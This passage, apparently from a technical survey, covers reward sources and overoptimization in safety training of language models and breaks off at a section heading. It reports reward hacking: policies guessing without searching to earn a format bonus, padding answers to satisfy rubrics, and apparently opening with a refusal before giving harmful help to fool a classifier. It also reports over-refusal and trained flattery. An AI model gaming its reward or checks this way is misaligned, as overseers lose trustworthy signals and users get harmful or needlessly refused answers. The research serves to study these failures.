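The small differences on the first two tasks could be due to chance, but AI labels did clearly better on harmlessness. This is stronger evidence than Amazon's because people rated the results and the comparison isolates the source of the labels. However, the harmlessness rate doesn't measure usefulness, so a policy that refused everything would score 100%. The policies were also small and the judge was much larger, so some of the benefit may have come from the judge's greater ability. The method still worked on summaries when the judge and policy were the same size.

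The team also tried leaving out the reward model and having the judge grade each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from the version with a reward model, again with judge and policy of equal size. Direct grading leaves no fitted reward model to go out of date as the policy changes. But it requires a call to a large model for every answer, and any bias in the judge reaches the policy directly.

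AI judges are inconsistent as well as biased, and the training algorithm can make this worse. In Rufus-Air's web-search stage, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model graded the policy's answers against a known correct one and could award partial credit. It sometimes gave the same answer different grades. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group, so if 15 answers get the same score and one scores higher, that one gets an advantage of 3.75 whether the gap is 1.0 or 0.1, even though a gap of 0.1 may be only grading noise. Chang and colleagues ran the stage with and without the division. The success rate on separate questions was higher without it at every matching point in training, at 55.8% to 64.8% compared with 49.7% to 58.7%. This was a single pair of runs, but it supports the worry about saturated classifiers that led some developers to drop the division.

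The same stage included a small bonus for answers in the right format. The policy learned to collect it by guessing without searching, so the team removed the bonus and then required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward. The policy can still satisfy this rule by making two pointless searches before answering from memory, so the team checks samples by hand.

### Written rules

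*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (OpenAI, 2024) has a language model check many small facts about an answer and combines the results with a formula. This leaves less to the model's discretion than asking it which answer is safer.

The method starts from the instructions researchers would otherwise have to write for human labellers. In the paper's example, a request calls for a firm refusal and labellers grade answers from 1 to 7. An answer that briefly apologises and says the model can't help gets a 7. Each undesirable feature, such as a judgemental tone, lowers the score by one point, and an answer that contains forbidden content gets a 1. A language model can apply rules this specific.

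The OpenAI team broke the rules down into yes-or-no statements, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer is judgemental". A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true of a given answer, and the total reward is

R = r_helpful + w₁ · φ₁ + w₂ · φ₂ + …

where r_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness, each φ is the estimate for one statement or combination of statements, and each w is its weight. To set the weights, the team generated synthetic answers of known quality and adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked them as the rules required.

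As an invented example, suppose the helpfulness model gives 3.0 to a full answer to a dangerous request and 0.5 to any refusal. Forbidden content has a weight of −2.5, a brief apology and refusal +1.0, and a judgemental tone −0.5. The full answer then gets 0.5, the polite refusal 1.5, and the same refusal in a judgemental tone 1.0. If the helpfulness model gave the full answer 5.0 instead, that answer would get the highest reward, 2.5, so the weights have to be fitted to the particular helpfulness model.

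OpenAI compared a policy trained this way with one whose safety data came from human annotators. In human evaluations, the policy trained on annotators' labels never gave an unsafe answer, but it answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. The policy trained on rules scored about 97% on both measures. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 97.1, compared with 91.7 for the policy trained on annotators' labels. F1 treats an unsafe answer and a needless refusal as equally serious, and by this measure even the policy trained for helpfulness alone did better than the one with human safety labels, scoring 95.8. Whether using rules is an improvement therefore depends on how bad the few additional unsafe answers are.

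The researchers suspect that the human labels did poorly because the instructions to annotators left gaps. For example, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US crisis line, which wouldn't help people in other countries. Clearer instructions might have fixed that, but the researchers would have had to collect the labels again, whereas they could change a rule in minutes. They were therefore comparing rules they could keep refining with labels that stayed fixed.

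The method avoids a large safety-labelling project but still depends on human judgment. Researchers wrote the content policy and the statements, labelled about 500 answers to tune the grading model's prompts, and used a helpfulness model trained on human preferences. The approach also works best when a good answer has a recognisable form, as a refusal does. There is no similar list of features for good advice to someone in a difficult marriage.

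### Rubrics

A rubric is a checklist for one prompt. OpenAI's safety rules apply to a category of requests, while a rubric can require that a recipe contain no shellfish because the user mentioned an allergy earlier. A language model usually writes the rubric, which makes it practical to have a different one for each of thousands of prompts.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each rubric item a weight and rewards the policy with the weighted share of items that an answer satisfies. On a medical benchmark, this worked better than having a judge give each answer a single overall grade. But it also gives the policy an incentive to pad its answers. Suppose the essential items have a combined weight of 5 and three optional items have a weight of 1 each. A short answer that satisfies only the essential items gets 5/8, or 0.63, while a longer one that also satisfies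 the optional items gets 1.

Amazon ran into this problem while training Rufus-Air to follow instructions. With about ten items per prompt, some of them optional, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers that tried to cover as many items as possible. The team then kept only the required items and gave a reward of 1 if an answer met all of them and 0 otherwise. Over 90 training steps, the average length fell from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600, while accuracy rose on all the instruction-following tests. The largest gain was on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, where accuracy rose from 31.1% to 55.8%.

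The data consisted of about 14,000 single requests and 13,000 conversations. A program checked the mechanical items, such as the number of paragraphs, and a language model checked the rest. People wrote the initial pool of instructions, and a larger Qwen3 model expanded it. If that larger model failed a prompt in all four attempts, the team dropped the prompt as probably impossible. This filter takes little compute and catches many broken rubrics, but it also removes prompts that are possible but too hard for the larger model.

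The all-or-nothing reward gets harder to obtain as the list grows. An answer with an independent 80% chance of satisfying each item passes a three-item list about half the time and a ten-item list only 11% of the time. Many GRPO groups would then contain no passing answers, and the policy would learn nothing from them. Short lists of necessary conditions avoid both this problem and the padding, but they don't measure how good an answer is beyond the minimum.

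### Why safety rarely has an answer key

The most reliable rewards come from tasks with checkable answers. In Rufus-Air's reasoning stage, 83.5% of the prompts asked for a final answer that a program could compare with a short correct one. In the coding stage, a program ran the policy's code against up to 50 tests. A person or a generator had to supply the answers and tests, but checking each new attempt takes almost no work. Good writing also doesn't help a wrong answer pass.

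Most safety questions have no such answer key. Whether to explain how a medicine becomes toxic, for example, depends on the person's purpose, the level of detail and what is already easy to find. Harm usually happens later and outside the conversation, so a program that checks only the text can't detect it. People also disagree about the right answer even when they have all the facts.

To build RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used programs to check whether responses followed precise instructions. In mathematics, they took a majority vote over many attempts to find candidate answers, then verified them by hand. For safety, they needed detailed guidelines, an AI judge and human checks of every example. They left out several categories in which people disagree about how a model should behave, including subjective questions. Even so, one example is a request for a guide to building a homemade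 tattoo gun. The benchmark's correct response is a refusal that cites the risk of infection, but many reasonable people would prefer instructions with safety advice.

A program can check some parts of safety, such as whether an agent deleted a file it had no permission to touch, or whether an answer contains a password from a confidential document. Rufus-Air's general tool-use stage already did something similar, rewarding the policy based on the final state of a database instead of the policy's own account of what it had done. But such tests cover only violations that someone anticipated, and they don't help with ordinary advice.

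### The reward sources compared

The table covers the rewards from this section and earlier ones, as well as guard classifiers, which label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The costs exclude training the policy.

| Reward source | Who judges | What text they judge | Cost to the developer | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New human comparisons | Hired labellers who follow the developer's guidelines | Recent answers from the policy or a related model | High, with about $500,000 for a small contract | Rewards labellers' shortcuts and goes out of date as the policy changes |
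| User ratings | People who use the product | Answers in their own conversations | Low once the product has users | Favours agreeable answers |
| Toxicity or sentiment classifier | Crowdworkers, trained annotators or reviewers, often years earlier | Online comments, invented examples or film reviews | Little beyond computing | Measures one narrow property and misreads unfamiliar text |
| Word ratings | Online workers | Single words | Almost nothing | Ignores context |
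| Guard classifier | People or language models, depending on the classifier | Prompts and chatbot answers | Little beyond computing | Ignores whether a safe answer is useful |
| Published reward model | The publisher's annotators and language models | Answers from many other models | Free to download, but needs its own hardware | Misjudges complex instructions and may suit the policy badly |
| AI judge | A language model with written principles | Stored pairs or the policy's current answers | A model call for each judgment | Favours certain styles or positions consistently |
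| Written rules and rubrics | A language model or program that checks items on a list | The policy's current answers | Time to write the rules, then one or more model calls per answer | Misses whatever the list omits and can encourage padding |
| Checkable answers | A program with a known answer or test | The policy's current answers | Low once the answers exist | Accepts a right answer reached by bad reasoning, and rarely applies to safety |

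## What happens when a model is trained against a fixed reward?

Most training runs use the same reward function from start to finish, even though the policy's text keeps changing. At first, the reward and answer quality usually rise together. Overoptimization begins when the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

### Why accuracy on ordinary text is not enough

Suppose one in every 1,000 responses from a policy is nonsense that a scorer wrongly gives its top score, and the scorer ranks everything else correctly. A developer who checks 500 random responses has a 61% chance of finding no errors. But if the policy writes 1,000 responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that the batch contains nonsense and the developer keeps it, even though the scorer is right about 99.9% of the policy's responses overall.

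Reinforcement learning can favor high-scoring responses even more strongly. With a KL coefficient β of 0.1, an error that adds two points to a response's reward multiplies that response's relative probability under the best policy by e^20, or about 485 million. A response that the starting model would write once in a million attempts would then make up almost all of the output.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish several causes of such failures. The mildest is random noise. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then

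expected gain in quality = gain in score · V_quality / (V_quality + V_noise)

where V is the variance. With variances of 1 and 0.25, a response that scores 3 points above average is only 2.4 points better on average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better response. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain why answers eventually get worse.

A reward model can misjudge text unlike its training data. For example, one that learned from short answers may keep preferring longer ones after people have stopped doing so. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to this effect. A reward model can also learn a correlation that isn't causal. Informative answers tend to be longer, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. A capable policy might also manipulate its score deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their own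 models were too weak to do this, and warned against extrapolating their results to models that could.

### Summaries that people liked less

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed overoptimisation with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, using PPO and the same reward model but different KL coefficients, so that some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with the posters' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, people liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, its scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

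This test used an earlier version of the reward model than the project's final one, which may have withstood more optimisation. The final version was fairly accurate on ordinary text. On news summaries, which were not in its training data, it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another (66.9%).

The same project compared reward models, which were fitted to human comparisons, with ROUGE, an existing metric of how much wording a summary shares with a human reference. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a policy trained with human feedback. The reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time on the latter summaries. When the researchers used each scorer to pick the best of a growing number of summaries, quality eventually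 fell with both, but it peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE. ROUGE is a crude measure, though, and a modern classifier might do better.

### A gold model in place of people

Finding exactly when quality starts to fall requires many judgments at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by using a large reward model, which they called the gold model, instead of people. It was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It chose the better response in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used 90,000 of these choices to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to score the policy's responses during training. Because the gold model defines quality in this experiment, they could measure precisely how much quality fell.

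For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple formula:

gold gain = d(a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the divergence itself is log n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficient a gives the initial rate of improvement and b the rate at which errors eat into it. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.

| Responses to choose from (approximate) | KL divergence | d | Gold gain |
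|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

With these numbers, choosing from 22,000 responses is no better than choosing from six. The proxy's own score would rise with every row of the table, roughly in proportion to d.

The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000. It then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000, which is good evidence that it generalizes beyond the data used to choose it. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies were more robust.

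For reinforcement learning, the formula has a logarithm:

gold gain = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients differ from those for best-of-n. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls to zero when d reaches 7.4, a KL divergence of 55 nats. The formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce either the improvement or the damage, so a divergence of 10 nats doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

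More training data for the proxy also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. The bigger policy therefore didn't overoptimize sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The gold model is a convenient but imperfect replacement for people. It has the same architecture as the proxies and may share errors with them that a person would notice. The experiment also assumes that the labels are right, so it leaves out cases like the copying summariser, where the labellers rewarded the wrong thing.

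Leaving out the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fit about as well, so the data support a rise and fall in the score more clearly than they support the formula's logarithmic term.

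### Training against Jev

A safety judge has a narrower job than a general reward model, and its errors may matter more. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to these errors during training. Jev is a commercial judge that responds to a fixed question with a probability instead of text. In this study, the question was whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society.

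To save money, developers can accept such a judge's confident verdicts and send only the rest to a stronger judge. If the judge assigns probability p to a response being harmful, its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. Lee and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 test items. A harmful response with a p of 0.07 or less therefore passes without a second check, an error they call a confident miss.

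Before any training, Jev confidently missed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, or 11.2%. It did not confidently flag any response that people had labelled harmless. Two open guard classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, missed similar numbers when the researchers sent the same proportion of verdicts to a stronger judge. They also missed many of the same responses. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of Jev's 30, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. Raising Jev's threshold to 0.99 reduced its misses to 1.9%, but the stronger judge would have had to check 63% of all responses.

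The researchers trained two policies, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, with GRPO for 300 steps each, usually in two runs with different random seeds. Each step used 32 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the pool, and the rest were borderline or ordinary requests. On harmful prompts, the main reward was 1 minus Jev's probability of harm. On the others, it was 1 minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal.

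Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, looked for harm in the responses but played no part in the reward. The researchers used their labels to calculate two quantities:

share = harmful responses that Jev confidently passed / all harmful responses

amount = harmful responses that Jev confidently passed / all responses to harmful prompts

The main Llama run shows why both the share and the amount are necessary. According to Qwen3Guard, 10.3% of responses to harmful prompts were harmful in the first 50 steps and 3.0% in the second half of training. Harmful responses that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses to harmful prompts, but their share of the harmful responses rose from 14.3% to 18.1%. The share rose because the harm that Jev could detect fell faster than the harm it confidently passed. Without the amount, the rising share could suggest that the policy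 was learning to get harm past the judge.

### Probabilities and 0/1 verdicts

The amount of passed harm, as measured by Qwen3Guard, fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. As measured by gpt-oss, it fell in 10 of the 11. The amount rose in both runs where the reward was 1 if Jev's probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The table shows the change for each pair of Llama runs between the first 50 steps and the second half of training.

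| Reward | Passed harm according to Qwen3Guard | Passed harm according to gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1.48% to 0.54%; 1.74% to 1.30% | 0.70% to 0.44%; 1.12% to 0.72% |
| Jev's 0/1 verdict | 2.41% to 3.93%; 2.00% to 3.74% | 1.42% to 1.98%; 1.49% to 2.16% |
| WildGuard's probability | 0.27% to 0.21%; 0.16% to 0.21% | 0.95% to 2.01%; 1.18% to 1.54% |

The problem with the 0/1 reward would not have shown up on a standard safety benchmark. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate still fell from 28.7% before training to about 16.5% after.

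With a 0/1 reward, a response with a p of 0.45 gets the same reward as one with a p of 0.01. Under this reward, all eight responses received equal rewards in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, so those groups gave the policy no training signal. With the probability reward, this happened in 70% to 75% of groups. Lee and colleagues add that the remaining groups gave an oversized signal under the 0/1 reward, because their rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.41 instead of 0.06. This explanation is less convincing because GRPO divided by each group's standard deviation in these runs, which cancels differences in scale.

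The division may have helped the probability reward. It turns the small gap between p = 0.01 and p = 0.06 into a full-sized advantage, so training still pushed the policy to improve responses that Jev already rated safe. Amplifying such small differences is risky when they are noise, but here they may have been informative.

The evidence against 0/1 rewards comes from one judge and one policy. When gpt-4o-mini supplied the 0/1 verdicts instead, passed harm again rose on Llama, but not significantly, and it fell slightly on Qwen. The researchers noticed afterwards that Qwen3Guard detected a significant rise only on medical and mental-health prompts, where the rise was 5.2 and 6.7 points with Jev's 0/1 verdicts. gpt-oss detected no significant change on those prompts, so the pattern needs a separate test.

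### Disagreement over WildGuard

Two Llama runs also used WildGuard's probability as the reward. Passed harm barely changed according to Qwen3Guard's labels, but it rose in both runs according to gpt-oss's. The rise was significant in the first run, where passed harm doubled. Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

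A third measure, StrongREJECT, supports the gpt-oss result. This benchmark grades how much useful help a response gives to a harmful request, and both trained policies scored worse than the starting model (0.046 and 0.031, compared with 0.018). HarmBench showed the opposite, with attack success falling to 4.0% and 6.3%. A classifier that relies on opening words could misclassify a refusal followed by real instructions, so it is plausible that the policies exploited this weakness, but no person checked these responses.

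### What people thought of the missed harm

Two annotators read 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with Jev. Among the 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% had a final human label of "harmful". Among the 18 that Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe rather than controversial, 11.1% did. Qwen3Guard therefore overstated the level of missed harm by a factor of seven to nine, though the samples are small. The audit can't show whether missed harm rose or fell during training, because it covered only the end.

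The annotators disagreed a lot, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). If a response counts as harmful when either annotator judged it harmful, 33.3% of the 60 responses were harmful. The final label followed one designated annotator unless that person couldn't decide.

Ten confidently passed responses in the whole audit ended up labeled "harmful". gpt-4o-mini caught none of them, and two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one, the same one. The annotators didn't agree that any of the ten was harmful, so some of the apparent misses may be hard cases that a reasonable judge could label either way, rather than signs of a serious shared blind spot.

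### Safer but less helpful

The Llama policies trained on Jev's probability became much less useful. With gpt-oss as the judge, their answers to 805 ordinary instructions beat the starting model's only 22.7% and 34.1% of the time. The reward on harmless prompts penalised refusals but didn't measure quality, so a short, poor answer got the same reward as a good one. Average answer length fell from 444 tokens to 183 and 283.

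Lee and colleagues fixed most of this by having Jev also rate helpfulness from 0 to 4. The reward on harmless prompts became

reward = expected rating / 4 − probability of refusal

The table gives the results at the end of training, with one figure for each run. The last column shows refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of borderline prompts that a model should answer.

| Policy and reward | Attack success on HarmBench | Preferred to the starting model | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard |
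|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 28.7% | n/a | 28.7% |
| Llama, Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 22.7%, 34.1% | 25.6%, 15.7% |
| Llama, with helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 59.4%, 53.2% | 42.8%, 22.9% |
| Qwen before training | 24.0% | n/a | 17.9% |
| Qwen, Jev's probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 16.8%, 19.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% |
| Qwen, with helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 44.1%, 46.5% | 70.2%, 26.6% |

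With the helpfulness rating, Llama became safer and more helpful than before training, but Qwen remained slightly less helpful than its starting model. Every trained Qwen policy in the table also refused more borderline prompts than before, even though the reward penalised refusals, so over-refusal is still unsolved. The two runs in the same table row can differ enormously, so a single run could have supported very different conclusions about refusals.

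All the training runs except the WildGuard ones relied on Jev, which outsiders can use only through a paid service. The policies were small models, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. They tested single requests rather than conversations. The only choice they fixed in advance was the rule for the confidence threshold. Training stopped after 300 steps, so passed harm might have risen with more training.

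### How classifiers and reward models fail differently

The difference is clear in the length of the outputs. The main reward model in Stiennon and colleagues' project overvalued long summaries. When labellers edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The policy trained against this reward model also wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered people's preference for them by about 5 points. Gao and colleagues mention that optimised InstructGPT policies sometimes wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones. With Jev, the answers got shorter because the original reward gave no credit for content.

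A general reward model usually captures some evidence about everything that labellers noticed, but it rewards signs of quality, such as length, as if they were quality itself. A safety classifier may be accurate about harm but measures nothing else, so a policy trained against it can become less helpful without exploiting any error. Both failures count as overoptimization if the term means that reward rises while performance on the intended objective falls. The reward model's failure would disappear if it reproduced human judgments perfectly, but even a perfect harm classifier would still allow useless answers.

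Whether a model learns to flatter also depends on what the labels recorded. If people approve of agreeable answers, a reward model trained on their feedback can learn to favour them, as OpenAI suspected in the case of GPT-4o. Labels for harm or toxicity don't record whether anyone enjoyed the answer, so a classifier trained on them is less likely to reward flattery, though it isn't trained to penalise it either.

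Training against either a reward model fitted to human preferences or an off-the-shelf classifier can make a model excessively cautious. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists excessive caution among the typical results of exploiting a reward model fitted to preferences, along with redundant text and imitation of style without substance. Refusals therefore don't prove that a developer used a safety classifier.

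### KL penalties and sharp peaks

A KL penalty works with any scorer because it depends only on the policy and the starting model, but it penalises useful and harmful changes alike. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without a penalty, so adding one acted like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) had better results with the penalty in *SuperHF*, which replaces PPO with supervised training on the policy's own best-scoring answers. The penalty lowered reward somewhat but greatly reduced reward hacking, which they measured through the similarity of the model's outputs.

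*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines training on tasks where the reward accepts some hacked answers as well as correct ones. The KL penalty held the policy to the starting model's mix of the two. In a setting where training without the penalty would have reduced hacking, a strong penalty removed that benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1% across 10 seeds. Such a penalty helps only if the starting model's mix is better than the one training would reach without it.

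Lee and colleagues also trained two Llama policies with a KL penalty ten times as strong and half the learning rate. These policies stayed much closer to the starting model, but gpt-oss chose their answers over the original ones only 37.0% and 35.5% of the time, little better than with the weaker penalty. Adding helpfulness to the reward helped far more, as one would expect when the problem is that the reward omits helpfulness rather than that the policy has moved too far.

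Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a replacement for the KL penalty. Their idea is that errors often appear as sharp peaks in the reward. If two nearly identical answers get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong, since true quality seldom changes so abruptly. They show that such jumps put a minimum on the reward model's extra Bradley-Terry loss:

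extra loss ≥ 2 · P · (sigmoid(K) − sigmoid(L·δ))²

Here P is the probability that two sampled answers lie within a distance δ of each other but differ in score by more than K. L limits how fast true quality can change with distance. If K is 2, L·δ is 0.5 and P is 50%, the extra loss is at least 0.067.

To keep the policy away from such peaks, they maximise

average reward − γ · ‖gradient of the average reward‖²

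The gradient is large where a small change to the policy's parameters would change the reward a lot, so the penalty favours flat regions. Estimating the penalty's effect requires calculating the gradient a second time at slightly shifted parameters.

In one run, a small Qwen model was trained on school mathematics with a language model as the judge. The gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge and the policy's real accuracy collapsed. The new penalty prevented this. Ackermann and colleagues report that it gave better results than a KL penalty with preference-trained reward models, rule-based rewards and AI judges. They also found that periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference model leads to flatter regions, which may explain why a similar change accounted for most of the gain in the 2025 experiment on Reddit summaries.

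The proof assumes continuous actions, whereas language models output discrete tokens. It also doesn't cover regions where the reward is flat but wrong, and a classifier's blind spot could easily be one. For example, if a judge gives every polite answer about a dangerous topic a p of about 0.02, the reward for those answers has no sharp peak to avoid.

### Stopping at the right time

Early stopping also works with any scorer, but the developer needs a measure other than the training reward to know when to stop. Stopping is easier to time when quality rises to a single peak and then declines, as in Gao's curves. The checkpoints from the Jev study were much less orderly. In one Llama run on Jev's probability, attack success was 3.3% after 100 steps, 1.3% after 200 and 15.3% after 300, so step 200 was the safest of these checkpoints. In a run on gpt-4o-mini's 0/1 verdicts, it was 73.0%, 1.7%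 and 7.7% at the same steps. Stopping that run at the first checkpoint would have kept a policy far more dangerous than the starting model. The most helpful checkpoint may also not be the safest. One run with the helpfulness rating was preferred most at step 200, when attack success was 11.0%, but was safest at step 300.

Miao and colleagues propose a way to detect reward hacking during training without new labels. They train the reward model to keep only the information it needs to predict preferences, then compare its internal representation of each new answer with its representations of the supervised model's answers. In their study, the answers that GPT-4 identified as hacked tended to be outliers. They flag an answer if fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would be that far from the supervised model's. About 1% of answers should be flagged even if nothing is wrong, so a rise to 20%, say,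 would be a reason to stop training.

This pattern appeared with four language models and 15 datasets. But the method requires a specially trained reward model and access to its internal state. A developer who rents a judge like Jev has neither, though a similar check might work with an open classifier.

### Combining scorers

An ensemble averages the scores of several scorers or takes the lowest, in the hope that the others won't overrate a response that one overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this with a gold model in place of people. Wolf and colleagues describe the improvements in that paper as limited. In their own experiments, they tried both the average and the lowest score, and found that combining reward models helped much less than pooling the labels.

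Safety classifiers make overlapping errors, which limits the benefit of combining them. If a developer had required a response to pass both Jev and Llama Guard 3, half of Jev's 30 confident misses would still have got through. That reduction is worthwhile, but if the two classifiers' errors had been independent, only about three would have got through.

Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to gpt-4o-mini during training was less successful. In the audit, gpt-4o-mini caught seven of the nine harmful responses in the uncertain range, but it also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. On Llama, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose to 49.7% and 39.3%, compared with 25.6% and 15.7% for Jev alone, with no clear gain in safety. A stronger judge might do better, since GPT-5.6 Sol flagged only 25.8% of the harmless responses in the same range. However, neither judge can correct harmful responses that Jev confidently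 passes, because only uncertain verdicts are sent to the judge.

### Fresh labels for a fixed classifier

Fresh labels correct the scorer where the policy now is. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of dividing a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each:

gold gain = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 4, one round gives a gain of 1.2 and four rounds give 4.0. The formula holds only if the coefficients stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up. It must fail when the rounds become very short. Under the formula, each extra round helps less than the one before, which fits the diminishing gains in Wolf and colleagues' simulated experiments.

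A developer can apply the same remedy to an open classifier by having people label the policy's recent outputs and retraining the classifier on them, but this gives up much of the saving that made the classifier attractive. With a commercial judge, the developer can only wait for the next version, which may not correct the relevant errors. Jev's next version still confidently missed 29 harmful responses on the test where its predecessor had missed 30.

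Anyone collecting new labels would also have to resolve the cases on which the two annotators disagreed. Several annotators per response and more precise guidelines would help, but both would cost more. Without them, a retrained classifier would learn one person's view of what counts as harmful, and the policy would then optimise against that view.

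## Must the test reward match the training reward to show anything about safety?

The test reward does not have to match the training reward. The right choice depends on what the developer wants to claim. A developer who reports that a policy's toxicity score fell might mean that the training algorithm worked, that the policy will stay polite in other situations, or that people will find its answers less toxic. These claims need different tests, and the training reward alone is enough only for the first.

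### What each test can show

Suppose a developer trains a policy against a toxicity classifier, using sentence openings from the web as prompts. The developer can then run four kinds of test.

| Test | What a good result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, similar prompts | The optimisation worked | Whether the policy exploits the classifier's errors |
| Same classifier, new kinds of prompts | The behaviour carries over | Whether the classifier is accurate on the new text |
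| Another measure of toxicity | The gain isn't confined to one classifier | Whether the two measures share errors |
| A measure of another property, such as helpfulness | Training didn't damage that property | Whether it damaged something nobody measured |

Testing a policy with the classifier used to train it, on prompts similar to the training prompts, can produce a disappointing result. Hugging Face's largest detoxified policy improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. But a good result is weak evidence of safety, because training improves the classifier's score whether the policy becomes less toxic or merely produces text that the classifier misjudges.

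New kinds of prompts might include long conversations, prompts in another language, or requests for help insulting a colleague. If the score stays good on these, the policy has learned something more general than how to continue web text politely. A second measure of toxicity tests for reward hacking, so it mattered that Yu and colleagues checked their rewritten comments with a classifier that was not used in the reward. A measure of another property tests for side effects, such as the loss of helpfulness in policies trained on Jev's harm probability.

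If the prompts and the judge both change, a bad result is hard to explain. The policy may have exploited the training reward, its behaviour may not have carried over to the new prompts, or the new judge may have a stricter standard. A good result is still encouraging, since changing both looks like the toughest test.

### Why keep the training reward?

The best argument for matching rewards comes from goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns to pursue the wrong goal even though its training reward was right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

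For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still got through the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Running right and collecting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

This conclusion depends on keeping the reward fixed. If the researchers had scored the agent on reaching the end of the level, the agent would have looked nearly perfect. If they had scored it on destroying enemies, a low score would have shown only that nobody had trained it to do that. Because they kept the coin reward and moved the coin, they could attribute the low score to the new situation.

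Even with the right reward, the raw score can mislead. In the follow-up *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since an agent can run into the coin by accident. The standard agent may have scored 3.63 points higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Similarly, a chatbot policy that never learned to refuse may still give harmless answers to many dangerous requests because it doesn't understand them.

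In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test, with no change to the reward. A developer whose policy fails in this way therefore needs different training prompts, and a more accurate reward model might not help at all.

### When does a failure count as goal misgeneralization?

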